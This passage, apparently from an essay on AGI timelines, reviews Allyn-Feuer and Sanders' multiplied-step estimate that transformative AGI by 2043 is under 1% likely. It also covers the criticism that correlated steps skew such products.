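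### Multiplying the steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, took the opposite approach. They tried to list every step needed for AGI by 2043 and gave each one a probability, assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded. AGI here meant AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they took to include physical work and large-scale deployment. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy essay contest, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%.

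| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
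| Economic depression does not derail it | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to 0.4%. Both men had reasons to be taken seriously. Sanders worked at OpenAI and had done well in several forecasting tournaments. Allyn-Feuer had said in 2016 that highly automated cars would not be close to commercial use by 2021, against the promises of several carmakers. (He counts this as a success, although by Kott and Perconti's rule Waymo's service in Phoenix would make it a miss.)

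Critics of this kind of argument reply that the steps are not independent. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each of five technical steps has a 90% chance of success if progress is easy and a 20% chance if it is hard. Each step then has a 55% chance overall, and multiplying five of those gives 5%. But the true chance that all five succeed is about 30%, because they tend to succeed or fail together.

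Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this and answered that their probabilities are already conditional, which in principle removes the problem. They also point out that success at one step can make a later one harder, since governments would be more likely to regulate AI, or go to war over it, if it were close to replacing most workers.

It is difficult to do this honestly. In the example, the conditional chances rise from 55% to 77%, 87% and then almost 90%, because each success is evidence that the problem is easy. The chances for the technical steps in the table do not rise this way. The lowest, 16%, applies if researchers have already found the algorithms and taught AI to learn faster than people. It is based on an estimate that the brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's figure. With her estimate, cost would be a much smaller obstacle.

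But raising that step from 16% to 100% brings the total only to 2.5%, so correcting it alone doesn't make the early dates likely. Even someone certain of the first three steps would get about 10%, because the estimates for robots, factories and the five possible derailments still lower the total. Much of the difference between this forecast and others therefore comes from its definition, which would exclude an AI that did all office work cheaply but couldn't fix a sink.

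Simply adding steps to the list also lowers the final probability, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit. To reach 10% with ten steps, a forecaster has to give the steps an average probability of about 79%. Someone in 1980 could have listed ten things that solar power and fusion each needed before becoming cheap, given each thing a 75% chance, and concluded that each technology had a 6% chance of succeeding.
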